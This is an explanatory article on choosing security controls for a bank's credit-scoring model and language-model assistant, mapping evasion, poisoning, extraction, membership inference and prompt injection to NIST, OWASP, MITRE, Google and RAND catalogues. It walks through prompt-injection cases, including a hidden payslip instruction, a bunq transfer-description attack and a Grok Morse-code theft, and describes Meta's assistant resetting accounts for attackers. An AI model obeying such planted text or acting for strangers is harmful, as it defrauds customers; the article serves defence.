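# Matching AI security controls to specific threats in credit scoring and AI assistants

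## Two AI systems in a bank and the attacks on them

Matching AI security controls to threats means choosing an AI system's defences according to the attacks it faces. A control is any technical or organisational measure that makes an attack less likely, less successful or less harmful. Most companies apply controls such as passwords, encryption and software patches to all their computers alike. AI systems need these as much as other software does, but they have further weaknesses because they learn from data and respond to it. An attacker can exploit these weaknesses without breaking into anything, by filling in a form, sending a document or asking many questions.

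The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies each attack by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It treats predictive AI, which sorts or scores things, separately from generative AI, which produces text and images. A bank may well run both kinds.

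### The lender and its data

A hypothetical mid-sized bank makes personal loans online. It uses a scoring model, which takes an applicant's data and estimates the probability that the loan will default. The bank fitted the model to ten years of its own loans. The bank declines applicants whose estimated probability is above 0.15 and uses the estimate to set the interest rate for everyone else.

Credit scoring models usually use demographic details, financial history, employment and income, the terms of the loan and the state of the economy, according to *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026). Applicants can easily misstate their income, but they can't easily change a credit bureau's record of missed payments. Inputs that an applicant can change or misstate are called mutable features. Niewzwaag and colleagues, who study online lending between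 individuals, alter only mutable features in their simulated attacks to keep them realistic.

The bank also runs an assistant, a language model that answers customers in the bank's app and summarises payslips, statements and emails for loan officers. It can look up accounts, so a single session can contain both text from strangers and private financial data.

Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems*, divide the life of a machine-learning system into data collection, dataset construction, training, deployment and additional learning after deployment. The table uses roughly these stages for the bank's two systems, gives the period of use its own row, and marks what an outsider can interact with.

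| Stage | Scoring model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The bank gathers old applications and their outcomes. Past borrowers wrote part of every record. | A supplier gathers text from the web. Anyone can publish a page, or buy a lapsed domain that a dataset still lists. |
| Training | Analysts clean the data and fit the model. Applicants have no reach here; suppliers of data and software do. | The supplier trains the model. The bank may tune it further on old conversations, which customers partly wrote. |
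| Deployment | The bank connects the model to its website. Suppliers of components have some reach. | The bank writes standing instructions and connects the account look-up. Suppliers of add-ons have some reach. |
| Use | Applicants supply inputs and see the decision and the rate. | Customers type messages. Employers, shops and complete strangers write the documents and emails it reads. |
| Retraining | New loans and their outcomes join the training data. | New conversations may join the tuning data. |

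An application that the bank scores today becomes a training record when the bank later retrains its model. In the documented cases of outsiders corrupting a model's training, the inputs also became training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe senders who sent millions of emails to distort what Gmail's spam filter learned, and someone who submitted near-copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-classification service, until it misclassified that family. Both services continuously updated their models with the data they received.

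The bank's training labels record whether the borrower repaid, so a fraudster who wants a record marked "repaid" has to get a loan and pay it back. This obstacle, which a spam filter lacks, makes the attack slow and expensive, though not impossible for a patient group. It doesn't stop insiders and suppliers, whom Kawamoto and colleagues count among the possible attackers wherever they provide data, models or code.

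### Five attacks

Evasion makes a model give the wrong output by changing its input at the time of use, without changing the model itself. At the bank, an applicant whose honest application would score 0.19 adds 8% to her declared income and two years to her time in her job, which lowers the score to 0.13, below the cut-off.

Poisoning means changing the training data, or a model under training, so that the finished model produces wrong outputs. It can degrade the model for everybody or plant a pattern that the attacker can use later, which Vassilev and colleagues call a backdoor. For example, a fraud ring could take out two hundred small loans, all naming the same invented employer, and repay every one. If the retrained model then associates that employer with repayment, the ring's members can name it again when they apply for large loans.

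In model extraction, the attacker reconstructs a model's behaviour or parameters from its answers to queries. For most purposes, the copy only has to perform about as well as the original. If the bank's website offers instant rate quotes, a competitor can submit thousands of made-up applications and fit its own model to the quotes.

Membership inference means finding out from a model's answers whether a given person's record was in the training data. It works because models tend to fit the records they trained on more closely than new ones, and the difference can show in their output. The bank's training data consists of past loans, so a positive result reveals that the person once borrowed there, which an employer or a former spouse might want to know.

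Prompt injection is text that makes an assistant follow an attacker's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to a basic property of language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel. They liken this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the conversation, and indirect when it sits in a document or message that the assistant reads. For example, a loan officer might ask the assistant to summarize a payslip in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to report the income as verified, written in white on the white margin.

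In Kawamoto and colleagues' terms, evasion and poisoning make a system malfunction, while extraction and membership inference leak information. Prompt injection can do either, depending on what the assistant can access. It can also affect the scoring model. If the officer copies a falsified income figure from the assistant's summary into the application, the injection becomes an evasion attack on that model.

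NIST is now expanding its taxonomy's coverage of assistants with tools. Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a public draft of the successor to the 2025 edition, appeared on 9 November 2026 and is open for comment until 18 December. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions in pursuit of a goal as well as answering, and points to a new separate index of attacks on them. (The draft writes "SI" where the older edition has "AI" because an executive order has federal agencies use "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.) The 2025 edition remains the latest final one, and NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025), a project that adapts a standard list of security controls to AI systems, names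 it as a directly related publication.

### Who attacks, and with what

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can change. Without one, no one can judge whether a model is secure. The applicant who inflates her income wants one approval, knows her own finances and perhaps some rumors from a web forum, and controls a few fields on one form. The competitor wants a copy of the model and can query the quote page. The author of a malicious email wants account data and may never see the assistant's reply.

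Researchers usually sort attackers' knowledge of a system into three levels. White-box attackers know everything about the system, including the model's design and training data, while black-box attackers know little or nothing and can at most send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and might know which inputs the model uses or hold data much like its training data. Few of the bank's attackers will ever have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it anyway to test a system against the worst case.

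Black-box attackers are weaker, but perhaps less so than one would hope. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques can evade classifiers with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. How easily an attacker could send that many to the bank's scoring model depends on which web page they use. Nobody can file 1,000 formal loan applications in one name without attracting attention, but a script might send 1,000 queries in a few minutes to a quote page that asks for no identification.

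An attacker can also make few queries to the bank's model. Attacks often transfer between models, so he can train a substitute on similar loan records, find which changes lower its score, and then try those changes on the bank's model.

Most people who attack AI systems for money probably use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using an optimisation algorithm. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, by users trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. A sensible threat model for the bank would include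 experts who use a substitute model, but would start with people who type an inflated figure.

### Measuring what an attack does

To tell whether an attack or a control made a difference, the bank needs to measure how well the scoring model works. A common measure is ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of defaulters that the model catches against the share of repayers it wrongly flags as the cut-off changes. The area equals the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, with ties counting half.

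$$\text{AUC} = P(s_D > s_R) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_D = s_R)$$

Here $s_D$ is the score of a randomly chosen defaulter and $s_R$ is the score of a randomly chosen repayer. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose two borrowers who will default score 0.30 and 0.12, and three who will repay score 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The model ranks five of the six defaulter-repayer pairs correctly, failing only on 0.12 against 0.20, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the defaulter who scored 0.30 misstates her income and her score falls to 0.08, the model ranks only three of the six pairs correctly. The AUC drops to 0.5, which is no better than ranking the borrowers at random.

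However, AUC does not reflect changes in scores that leave the ranking intact. If every applicant inflates income and every score falls by half, the AUC stays the same, but the bank, with its cut-off fixed at 0.15, would start approving people it used to decline.

The AUC of 0.83 in the example is the model's clean performance, meaning its performance on inputs that nobody has manipulated. Security controls can lower it. Vassilev and colleagues describe an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness, the ability to withstand attack. A control might raise the AUC under attack from 0.5 to 0.7 but lower the clean AUC from 0.83 to 0.79. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many applicants cheat and how much each of them costs the bank.

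A control's measured performance under attack is also only as reliable as the attack used to test it. Suppose the bank starts to flag any declared income more than 50% above the median for the applicant's occupation. The rule would look excellent if tested on last year's fraudulent applications, but an applicant who knows the rule can declare 45% above the median and exaggerate something else. This is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or recomputes with knowledge of the defence. Many published defences failed because they had not been tested against such attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite one paper whose attacks bypassed ten methods of detecting manipulated inputs and another whose attacks circumvented thirteen defences. They also point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that some cryptography has, so confidence in a control has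 to come mostly from testing, and a new attack can undo that confidence.

### Matching a control to a step

A control works by blocking a specific step in an attack. The applicant's evasion succeeds only if she guesses which fields move the score, she enters a false value, the bank fails to check it, and the model lowers its estimate of risk. Limiting repeated quotes makes guessing harder. Verifying income catches the false value before the bank relies on it. Training the model on manipulated applications weakens its response to the false value. The bank should encrypt the connection for other reasons, but encryption doesn't block any of these steps because the false income still reaches the model.

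A control that works well against one attack may be useless against a related one. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record. By definition, it limits membership inference, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, but it gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model. Sometimes one control helps against two attacks, because extraction is often a step towards another attack. An applicant with a good copy of the scoring model can rehearse an evasion in private, so a control that makes the model harder to copy also makes that rehearsal harder.

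The attack on the assistant works only if the hidden line in the payslip reaches the model, the model acts on it, and the assistant can do something useful to the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe systems designed on the assumption that the first two conditions will be met and that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output. If the assistant cannot look up accounts while it reads an uploaded document, a planted instruction to fetch somebody's balance will fail.

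## What general security policies miss

The bank's general security policy, which covers all its systems alike, has six lines:

1. Authentication: staff and customers sign in with a password and a second factor, and staff can open only the systems their jobs require.
2. Encryption: the bank encrypts stored data and every connection.
3. Patching: administrators install security updates within fourteen days.
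4. Network separation: the servers that hold models and training data sit on an internal network that outsiders can't reach directly.
5. Logging: systems record log-ins, file access and requests, and the security team looks into anything unusual.
6. Staff training: employees take a yearly course on phishing, passwords and reporting.

This is a decent policy, and it protects a bank against more serious problems than adversarial machine learning. The table shows how each line of the policy affects the five attacks. "Stops" means the line completely blocks at least one route for the attack, and "slows" means it makes the attack harder to carry out or easier to notice.

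| Policy line | Evasion | Poisoning | Model extraction | Membership inference | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Untouched: the applicant signs in as herself | Stops outsiders from editing records; borrowers still create them | Slows it if quotes require a log-in | Slows it if quotes require a log-in | Untouched: the author of a document needs no account |
| Encryption | Untouched | Stops tampering in transit; false records arrive intact | Stops thieves from reading a stolen model file; queries still work | Untouched: the leak is in the model's answers | Untouched |
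| Patching | Untouched | Stops break-ins through known flaws | Stops break-ins through known flaws | Untouched | Slows what a hijacked assistant can do next |
| Network separation | Untouched | Stops outsiders from reaching the training servers | Stops outsiders from reaching the model file | Untouched | Slows it by closing some routes for sending data out |
| Logging | Slows repeated attempts | Slows insiders, who leave a trace | Slows it if someone notices the number of queries | Slows it a little: a few queries look normal | Slows it, mostly after the event |
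| Staff training | Untouched | Slows theft of analysts' passwords | Slows theft of analysts' passwords | Untouched | Untouched: staff can't see white text on white |

The attacks marked "stops" in the table all involve a break-in, in which someone reads a file or changes a record without permission. Evasion, membership inference and prompt injection don't require a break-in, so nothing in the table stops them.

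### Why the gaps exist

One reason general security policies miss these attacks is that the attacker may be a legitimate user who sends valid input. An applicant who misstates her income can pass authentication, which only confirms her identity, and an input check that only requires income to be a positive number. A competitor can copy the model by requesting several thousand quotes through the bank's quote page, where each request is a normal use of the page.

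Patching fails for a different reason. A programmer can fix a bug in ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines and sending out an update, but the scoring model has no faulty line to correct. It lowers its estimate of risk when declared income rises because, in ten years of loans, people with higher incomes repaid more often. An applicant who lies about income exploits this pattern, and removing it would make the model worse for honest applicants. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) note in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft, that some vulnerabilities are inherent to a model or its training data and can be hard to mitigate even after someone has found them. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) also warn in *SAFE-AI*, a framework from the US research organisation MITRE, that assessors whose criteria come from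 traditional IT systems may overlook threats specific to AI.

Training data shapes a model's behaviour much as code shapes an ordinary program's, but few companies protect their data as well as their code. At the bank, a second programmer must approve every change to the website's code, but nobody approves the 40,000 loan records that enter the next training run, so the fraud ring's two hundred small loans get in. *General controls*, guidance from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists the assets that a security programme should also cover once a company uses AI. They include training, validation and test data, model parameters, experiment records, and documents that software automatically inserts into a model's input. The guidance also notes that ordinary developers normally avoid working with sensitive data, whereas developing a model typically requires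 it.

Data's influence on a model also creates a privacy problem that encryption can't solve. Kressel and colleagues advise that if a model has changed after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume the model now contains that information and protect the model accordingly. Even if the bank encrypts its loan database perfectly, the answers on its public quote page may still depend on what the model learned from that database.

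The assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection mainly because instructions and data arrive in the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compared this with SQL injection, but in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C considers the comparison dangerous because SQL injection has a real cure. With a parameterised query, the programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the user's text separately, so the database can never execute that text. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and has no built-in distinction between a command and a payslip. Developers can make injection harder by training the model to favour their instructions or by marking which text is data. Blocking known phrases is less effective because an attacker can reword them endlessly.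 David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf, and thinks no one may ever fully fix this.

### The case that AI security is mostly ordinary security

Many practitioners think academic attacks on AI models matter less than researchers suppose. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) first stated this view in the form still cited today. Academic attacks often rely on gradients, which measure how much a model's output changes when each input changes slightly, so an attacker who can compute them knows exactly what to alter. The paper argues that abundant real-world evidence shows attackers using simple tactics instead, and that practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against the academic attacks.

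In their 2023 talk on the paper, they reported searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, for counterexamples. They found no incident that stemmed from gradient computations or from adversarial examples (inputs crafted to fool a model). Their other evidence came from the phishing detector whose attackers used the decades-old tricks of cropping and blurring images.

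They also argue that attackers take the route that needs the least money and effort, and that the model is seldom the only obstacle. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and the first ones block attacks at scale, such as those that need many queries. A spammer has to get past every layer and doesn't see the result at once. Human expertise can also replace computation. In a 2021 contest to evade an anti-phishing model with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the attack with the fewest queries may not have taken the least effort. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four top security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave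 a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

Later work agrees. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE's public case list, and argues that better system design could have reduced the risk. Academics had carried out some of the attacks without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detection system. It relies on an earlier statement by Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so it adds little independent evidence.

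The evidence that attackers use simple methods is fairly good, but that doesn't mean general controls stop them. Patches and passwords don't stop someone from blurring a logo to get past a phishing detector, or a credit applicant from typing a larger income, even though neither attack requires any computation. The evidence does undermine the case for buying an expensive defence against expert attackers before dealing with amateurs. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

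Incidents are also hard to count. A successful evasion of the scoring model looks like a bad loan, so the bank writes it off with its other bad loans and no incident database includes it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge a similar uncertainty near the end of their talk, when they return to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### What the incident counts show

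The largest recent set of figures comes from IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), which summarises a study of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches. About one in five reported an attack on their AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier (IBM, 2025). Of those attacked, 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI systems, down from 97%. Common causes included compromised connections to other software, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services.

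The 92% needs a base rate. IBM also found that only 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures describe the same 602 organisations, about 361 had no such controls, and about 110 of those (30%) suffered an AI-related breach, compared with about 10 (4%) of the 241 with controls. This large difference supports the view that ordinary discipline prevents a lot of harm. It is surely somewhat inflated, because a company that has just had a breach is more likely to judge its controls improper, and one that neglects access to its AI probably neglects other things too.

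Other figures from the same study, however, suggest that a general policy is not enough. Joos (2026) reports in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* that attackers came in through a connection, a linked application or a cloud mistake at about one in five affected companies, which leaves most of the entry points unexplained. The six-line policy also handles the costliest AI incidents worst. Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, cost $6.07 million on average and prompt injection $5.89 million, against $4.99 million for breaches of all kinds. IBM's researchers, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, distinguish these "behavioral attacks" from traditional exploits because they affect how a model reasons and responds.

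OWASP's yearly ranking of risks for applications built on language models shows how far expert opinion can differ from the incident record. OWASP based 75% of the 2026 ranking on practitioners' votes and, for the first time, 25% on data from 6,639 recorded incidents, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Prompt injection came first again, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) also reports, even though the databases contain few cases of it. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which companies work so hard to block the attack that few successes become public. That may be right, but the count would also be low if the attack were rare, so the ranking mostly reflects what practitioners fear.

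Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a separate OWASP report on agentic systems, in which prompt injection was behind most of the incidents collected. The report also covers ordinary software tampering. In March 2026 someone placed a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models, and programmers downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in three hours. A company that separates its networks and reads its logs has a better chance of containing such an attack. Installing updates promptly would have made it worse, because the people at risk were those who updated during those three hours.

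Both OWASP and the NIST draft by Megas and colleagues retain general security controls. OWASP considers the ISO 27000 family of security standards applicable to AI systems, provided that companies also account for attacks on development, inputs and the running system. The NIST draft assumes that a cybersecurity programme already exists.

### Three cases

In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a customer €0.02 and wrote an instruction in the transfer description. When the customer asked the assistant for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and produced a fake request to re-authenticate inside the bank's own app. This was a controlled demonstration, and no customer lost money. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, which sells security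 for AI agents.

None of the six lines would have stopped the attack, since the transfer was genuine. The bank had filters against prompt injection, but these can catch crude attempts and missed one that resembled ordinary transaction text. The remedies Blue41 discussed with the bank show that the assistant was receiving strangers' text unnecessarily, and that this text wasn't clearly separated from its instructions. The bank also had too few restrictions on links in the assistant's replies and monitored those replies too little.

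Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* describes a cryptocurrency theft in May 2026. An attacker sent a digital membership token to a wallet associated with the chatbot Grok, which raised Grok's permissions on a trading service. He then had Grok translate a message in Morse code and pass it to the service's own bot, which treated the translation as an order and transferred about $200,000 in cryptocurrency. On this account, the service made a familiar access-control mistake by letting a stranger's gift expand a user's permissions. The trading bot also should have required confirmation from the wallet's owner before acting on text from another model, a control that general security policies are much less likely to mention.

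Meta's support assistant is the best example for the sceptics, though it lies outside finance. The Indian Express' *How hackers used Meta's own AI to break into Instagram accounts* (2026) describes how attackers took over prominent accounts in mid-2026 by asking the assistant to link the accounts to a new email address. The assistant sent the verification code to that address, which the attackers controlled, and then offered to reset the password. Nobody had made it check that the person asking owned the account. The newspaper calls this prompt injection, but the attackers made their request directly and hid no instruction in any document.

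A bank whose policy already requires two-factor login can avoid Meta's mistake by applying that rule to account changes made through its assistant. The rule would have made no difference at bunq, because the customer who asked about her transactions was the account's rightful owner.

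## How frameworks and financial rules link controls to attacks

Few lenders have the staff to work out for themselves which control would stop which attack. Several organisations publish catalogues that help by pairing the two. For evasion, five of these catalogues recommend rather different controls and give hardly any information on how well they work. European law also names some of these attacks but leaves the choice of controls largely to the lender.

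### How NIST builds a control overlay

A control overlay adapts a standard list of security controls to one kind of system. NIST's standard list, SP 800-53, covers everything from access rights to emergency power and gives each control a code. In January, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of its first overlay, which covers predictive AI and therefore scoring models.

NIST assumes that the organisation already runs a security programme and has implemented the catalogue's "moderate" baseline, a ready-made selection of controls for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. The bank's six-line policy is roughly a small version of that baseline. The overlay then only has to cover what the baseline leaves out or what works differently for AI. A small lender that never implemented the baseline would be adding refinements to controls it doesn't have. NIST plans to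 revisit the assumption after hearing from reviewers.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives each attack a code, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. The first two digits after the point indicate the attacker's goal. Codes starting with .01 cover attacks that make a model useless to everyone, .02 covers attacks that produce particular wrong outputs, and .03 covers information leaks. NIST maps these attacks to controls by looking in SP 800-53 for those that would prevent or limit each one.

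In the last step, NIST tailors each control to AI by changing its wording, filling in a blank or adding an explanation. For example, the catalogue requires organisations to scan for vulnerabilities but lets them decide how often. The overlay specifies scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. This is the only blank NIST has filled in so far. The other ten entries it has written out add only explanation.

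NIST tailors the controls to two uses of predictive AI, neither of them in finance. One predicts when machines will need maintenance. The other screens job applications. Outsiders write the input, the model does the first sorting, and the employer later updates the model with the results of its interviews and hires. This resembles lending quite closely, so a lender could adapt much of the second case.

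### Three entries decoded

The table translates three of the draft's entries, with the attack codes spelled out.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | When it applies | Attacks behind the codes | What NIST adds for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Yes | Throughout | .011 model poisoning, .013 data poisoning | People, services and training pipelines get only the access they need. Each pipeline should preferably have its own identity. |
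| SA-15(01), quality metrics | No | Training and deployment | .022 evasion | The organisation sets measurable standards, which can include resilience to known attacks, and doesn't deploy a model that misses them. |
| SI-04(02), automated real-time monitoring | Yes | Throughout | .031 model extraction | Tools track all activity around the data and the model and alert staff to unusual patterns. |

At the bank, least privilege would mean that the program that trains the scoring model can read loan records but not change them, and that a password stolen from the marketing department doesn't give access to the training data. This works against people who tamper with records, but not against the fraud ring, whose two hundred small loans are genuine records.

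The entry on quality metrics is probably the most useful of the three for a scoring model. The bank could require an AUC of at least 0.80 on clean data and at least 0.72 when simulated applicants inflate their income, and refuse to deploy a model that misses either threshold. NIST leaves the organisation to set these thresholds. It also does not specify which attack to simulate, and almost any model will pass if the attack is weak enough. The entry does not explain how to improve a model that fails.

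In NIST's entry on monitoring, the explanation doesn't match the code. NIST expects automated tools to identify attempts at poisoning and evasion as well as model extraction, but the only code attached is for model extraction. The code seems more realistic, because five thousand quote requests from one address stand out in a log, while a single application that overstates income by 8% looks like any other.

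The draft has bigger gaps elsewhere. Four of the eleven written entries carry the code for evasion, and all four concern analysis: studying the effects of a change, modelling threats, setting metrics and reusing lessons from earlier systems. None of them makes the model less sensitive to a false income or checks whether the income is true. No entry carries the taxonomy's separate code for backdoor poisoning, the fraud ring's method. It is also unclear why a control against denial of service (attacks that overload a system) carries the code for model extraction, though perhaps it is because both can involve many queries.

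NIST calls the list incomplete, so it may well fix some of this. Another 48 controls don't have entries yet. They include input validation, which rejects data that breaks set rules, and output filtering. Because the underlying catalogue is so general, they also include automatic voltage control for power equipment.

### The state of the project

NIST planned to publish a draft of this overlay and a volume on the method by the end of June 2026. Volumes on generative AI, AI developers and agents would follow, with final versions of everything in 2027 if resources allowed. The 20 October 2026 version of the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offers only the August 2025 concept paper and the January outline. NIST therefore appears to have missed its June deadline and not to have published a full draft of any overlay yet.

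On the same day, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), under the executive order of 29 September that also changed the wording of the draft taxonomy. The change doesn't affect the content, and older documents keep their titles, so a lender may need to search under both names.

NIST's overlays for the bank's assistant will come later than those for the scoring model. The assistant falls under the planned volume on generative AI, and probably also the one on agents, because it can look up accounts. NIST intends organisations to combine overlays in such cases.

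### Where adversarial training appears

Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training, in which a model learns from manipulated inputs with their correct labels, as one of three kinds of defence that have proved resilient against evasion. NIST derives a draft overlay from their taxonomy, but none of the overlay's 59 controls is adversarial training.

The draft probably omits adversarial training because SP 800-53 has no such control, and the mapping draws only on that catalogue. Differential privacy, which limits membership inference, does appear in the draft because SP 800-53 already lists it as a way to de-identify data. NIST has asked reviewers whether to add controls from outside the catalogue, and adversarial training would be an obvious candidate. For now, the bank could justify it under the entry on quality metrics, as a way to get a model to pass the test.

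MITRE's SAFE-AI framework has the same limitation for the same reason. Kressel and colleagues selected 100 controls from SP 800-53 and assigned them to threats separately for four parts of a system: the environment it runs in, the AI platform, the model and the data. They list three controls against evasion, all for the platform: monitoring accounts for unusual use, detecting unsanctioned information and validating input. They list none for the model, which is what an evasion attack fools.

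Of those three controls, only input validation is in the moderate baseline. Account monitoring of this kind is in the high baseline, and detection of unsanctioned information is in no baseline. A lender that meets only the moderate baseline, which NIST assumes as a starting point, would therefore have just one of the controls MITRE lists against evasion. It could satisfy that control with a rule that income must be a positive number.

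Kressel and colleagues note what risk remains after the controls are applied, which the NIST draft doesn't do. For evasion, they concede that carefully crafted input is difficult to prevent, and give the example of tax forms that reach a model without a person checking them first. An online loan application is similar. They treat altered documents as a separate threat, which would include an applicant editing a payslip, and suggest that people spot-check the results.

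Google takes nearly the opposite view of evasion. *Controls*, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), assigns only one control specifically to model evasion, "adversarial training and testing", which it also lists against prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive data, inference of sensitive data and insecure output. The other protections against evasion are measures that apply to every risk, such as red teaming, in which a company attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. Google assigns input validation only to prompt injection.

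The five risks are less impressive than they sound. Google describes the inputs as prompts, so it seems to have assistants in mind more than scoring models. It also puts training and testing in one entry, although testing a model doesn't make it more robust. A bank that ran a few attacks against its model and changed nothing could claim the same control as one that retrained its model.

*Input threats*, a chapter of OWASP's online guide AI Exchange, lists adversarial training as a control against evasion. OWASP says the method also helps against poisoning when the poisoned records are adversarial examples. It warns that generating the examples adds a lot of computation to training, that the model can overfit, and that the protection may not extend to new attacks. According to OWASP, no ISO/IEC standard covers adversarial training yet.

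The chapter also distinguishes between variants of an attack, which the others mostly don't. Query limits and less precise confidence scores slow down an attacker who experiments on the bank's own model. OWASP removes both from the list for transfer attacks, in which the attacker experiments on a substitute model, and adds controls against model theft. It also leaves both out for attackers who use a backdoor they planted earlier, since they already know which input will work. A lender can use these lists to choose controls for each attack method.

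### Loose matches

Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) wrote *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* for the research organisation RAND to help organisations choose safeguards for each phase of an AI system's life. They do not mean it to replace compliance frameworks or legal advice. Much of the part on design, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, is sensible, such as the advice to verify training data with digital signatures, but some of its pairings of controls with attacks are hard to defend.

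RAND lists restricted entry to rooms with sensitive data as a control against "input manipulation", which is another name for evasion. An applicant who inflates her income does not need to enter the building. Restricted entry could help indirectly, by stopping an intruder from copying the model in the server room and practising an evasion on the copy. But if links this indirect count, every security measure helps against every attack, and the list no longer helps anyone choose between controls.

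RAND lists training employees to recognise social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information) as a control against input manipulation and prompt injection. This training could help if a caller persuades a loan officer to paste suspicious text into the assistant, but it won't help with white text hidden on a white payslip. RAND also recommends a firewall that scans requests for attack signatures, but it wouldn't catch a false income, which has no such signature.

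RAND recommends penetration tests of trust boundaries and access controls under the misleading name "adversarial robustness testing". These tests check whether someone can break into a system, so a bank could pass them even if any applicant could fool its scoring model.

RAND is partly right to list differential privacy as a control against data poisoning, but its explanation, that differential privacy makes malicious data injection less likely, is wrong. Anyone who could add a record before still can. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the model, so a single poisoned record achieves little. That limit weakens as the number of poisoned records grows, so it gives less protection against the fraud ring, which has two hundred.

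To check whether a control fits an attack, a bank can ask which step of the attack the control would block. A locked server room doesn't block any step of the applicant's attack, so the bank should justify the lock on other grounds and leave it out of its plan against evasion.

### What a catalogue can tell a lender

The table compares what the five catalogues assign specifically to evasion.

| Catalogue | Controls assigned to evasion | Adversarial training? |
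|---|---|---|
| NIST, draft overlay | Impact analyses, threat modelling, quality metrics, reuse of threat information | Not listed |
| Kressel and colleagues | Account monitoring, detection of unsanctioned information, input validation | Not listed against evasion |
| Google | Adversarial training and testing | Yes, and against four other risks |
| OWASP | Limits on access and queries, monitoring, vaguer confidence scores, detection of manipulated input, several ways to harden the model | Yes, with some benefit against poisoning |
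| RAND, design phase | Penetration tests, staff training, firewall, restricted entry | Not listed |

None of the catalogues' controls for evasion involves checking an applicant's statements against an independent source, such as an employer or a tax office. This is probably because the catalogues have to suit every industry, and inputs such as photographs and malware have no equivalent source to check against. The omission is serious for a lender. OWASP comes closest to addressing it, explaining that evasive inputs can be entirely valid in form and meaning, so conventional validation misses them.

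Catalogues are still useful for finding attacks a lender hadn't thought of and for giving its security staff, data scientists and auditors the same names for them. Google's list also shows who can apply each control. It assigns cleaning training data to the companies that create models, and setting permissions for agents to the companies that use the models. The bank creates its scoring model and buys its assistant, so it can clean the scoring model's training data but has to rely on its supplier to clean most of the assistant's.

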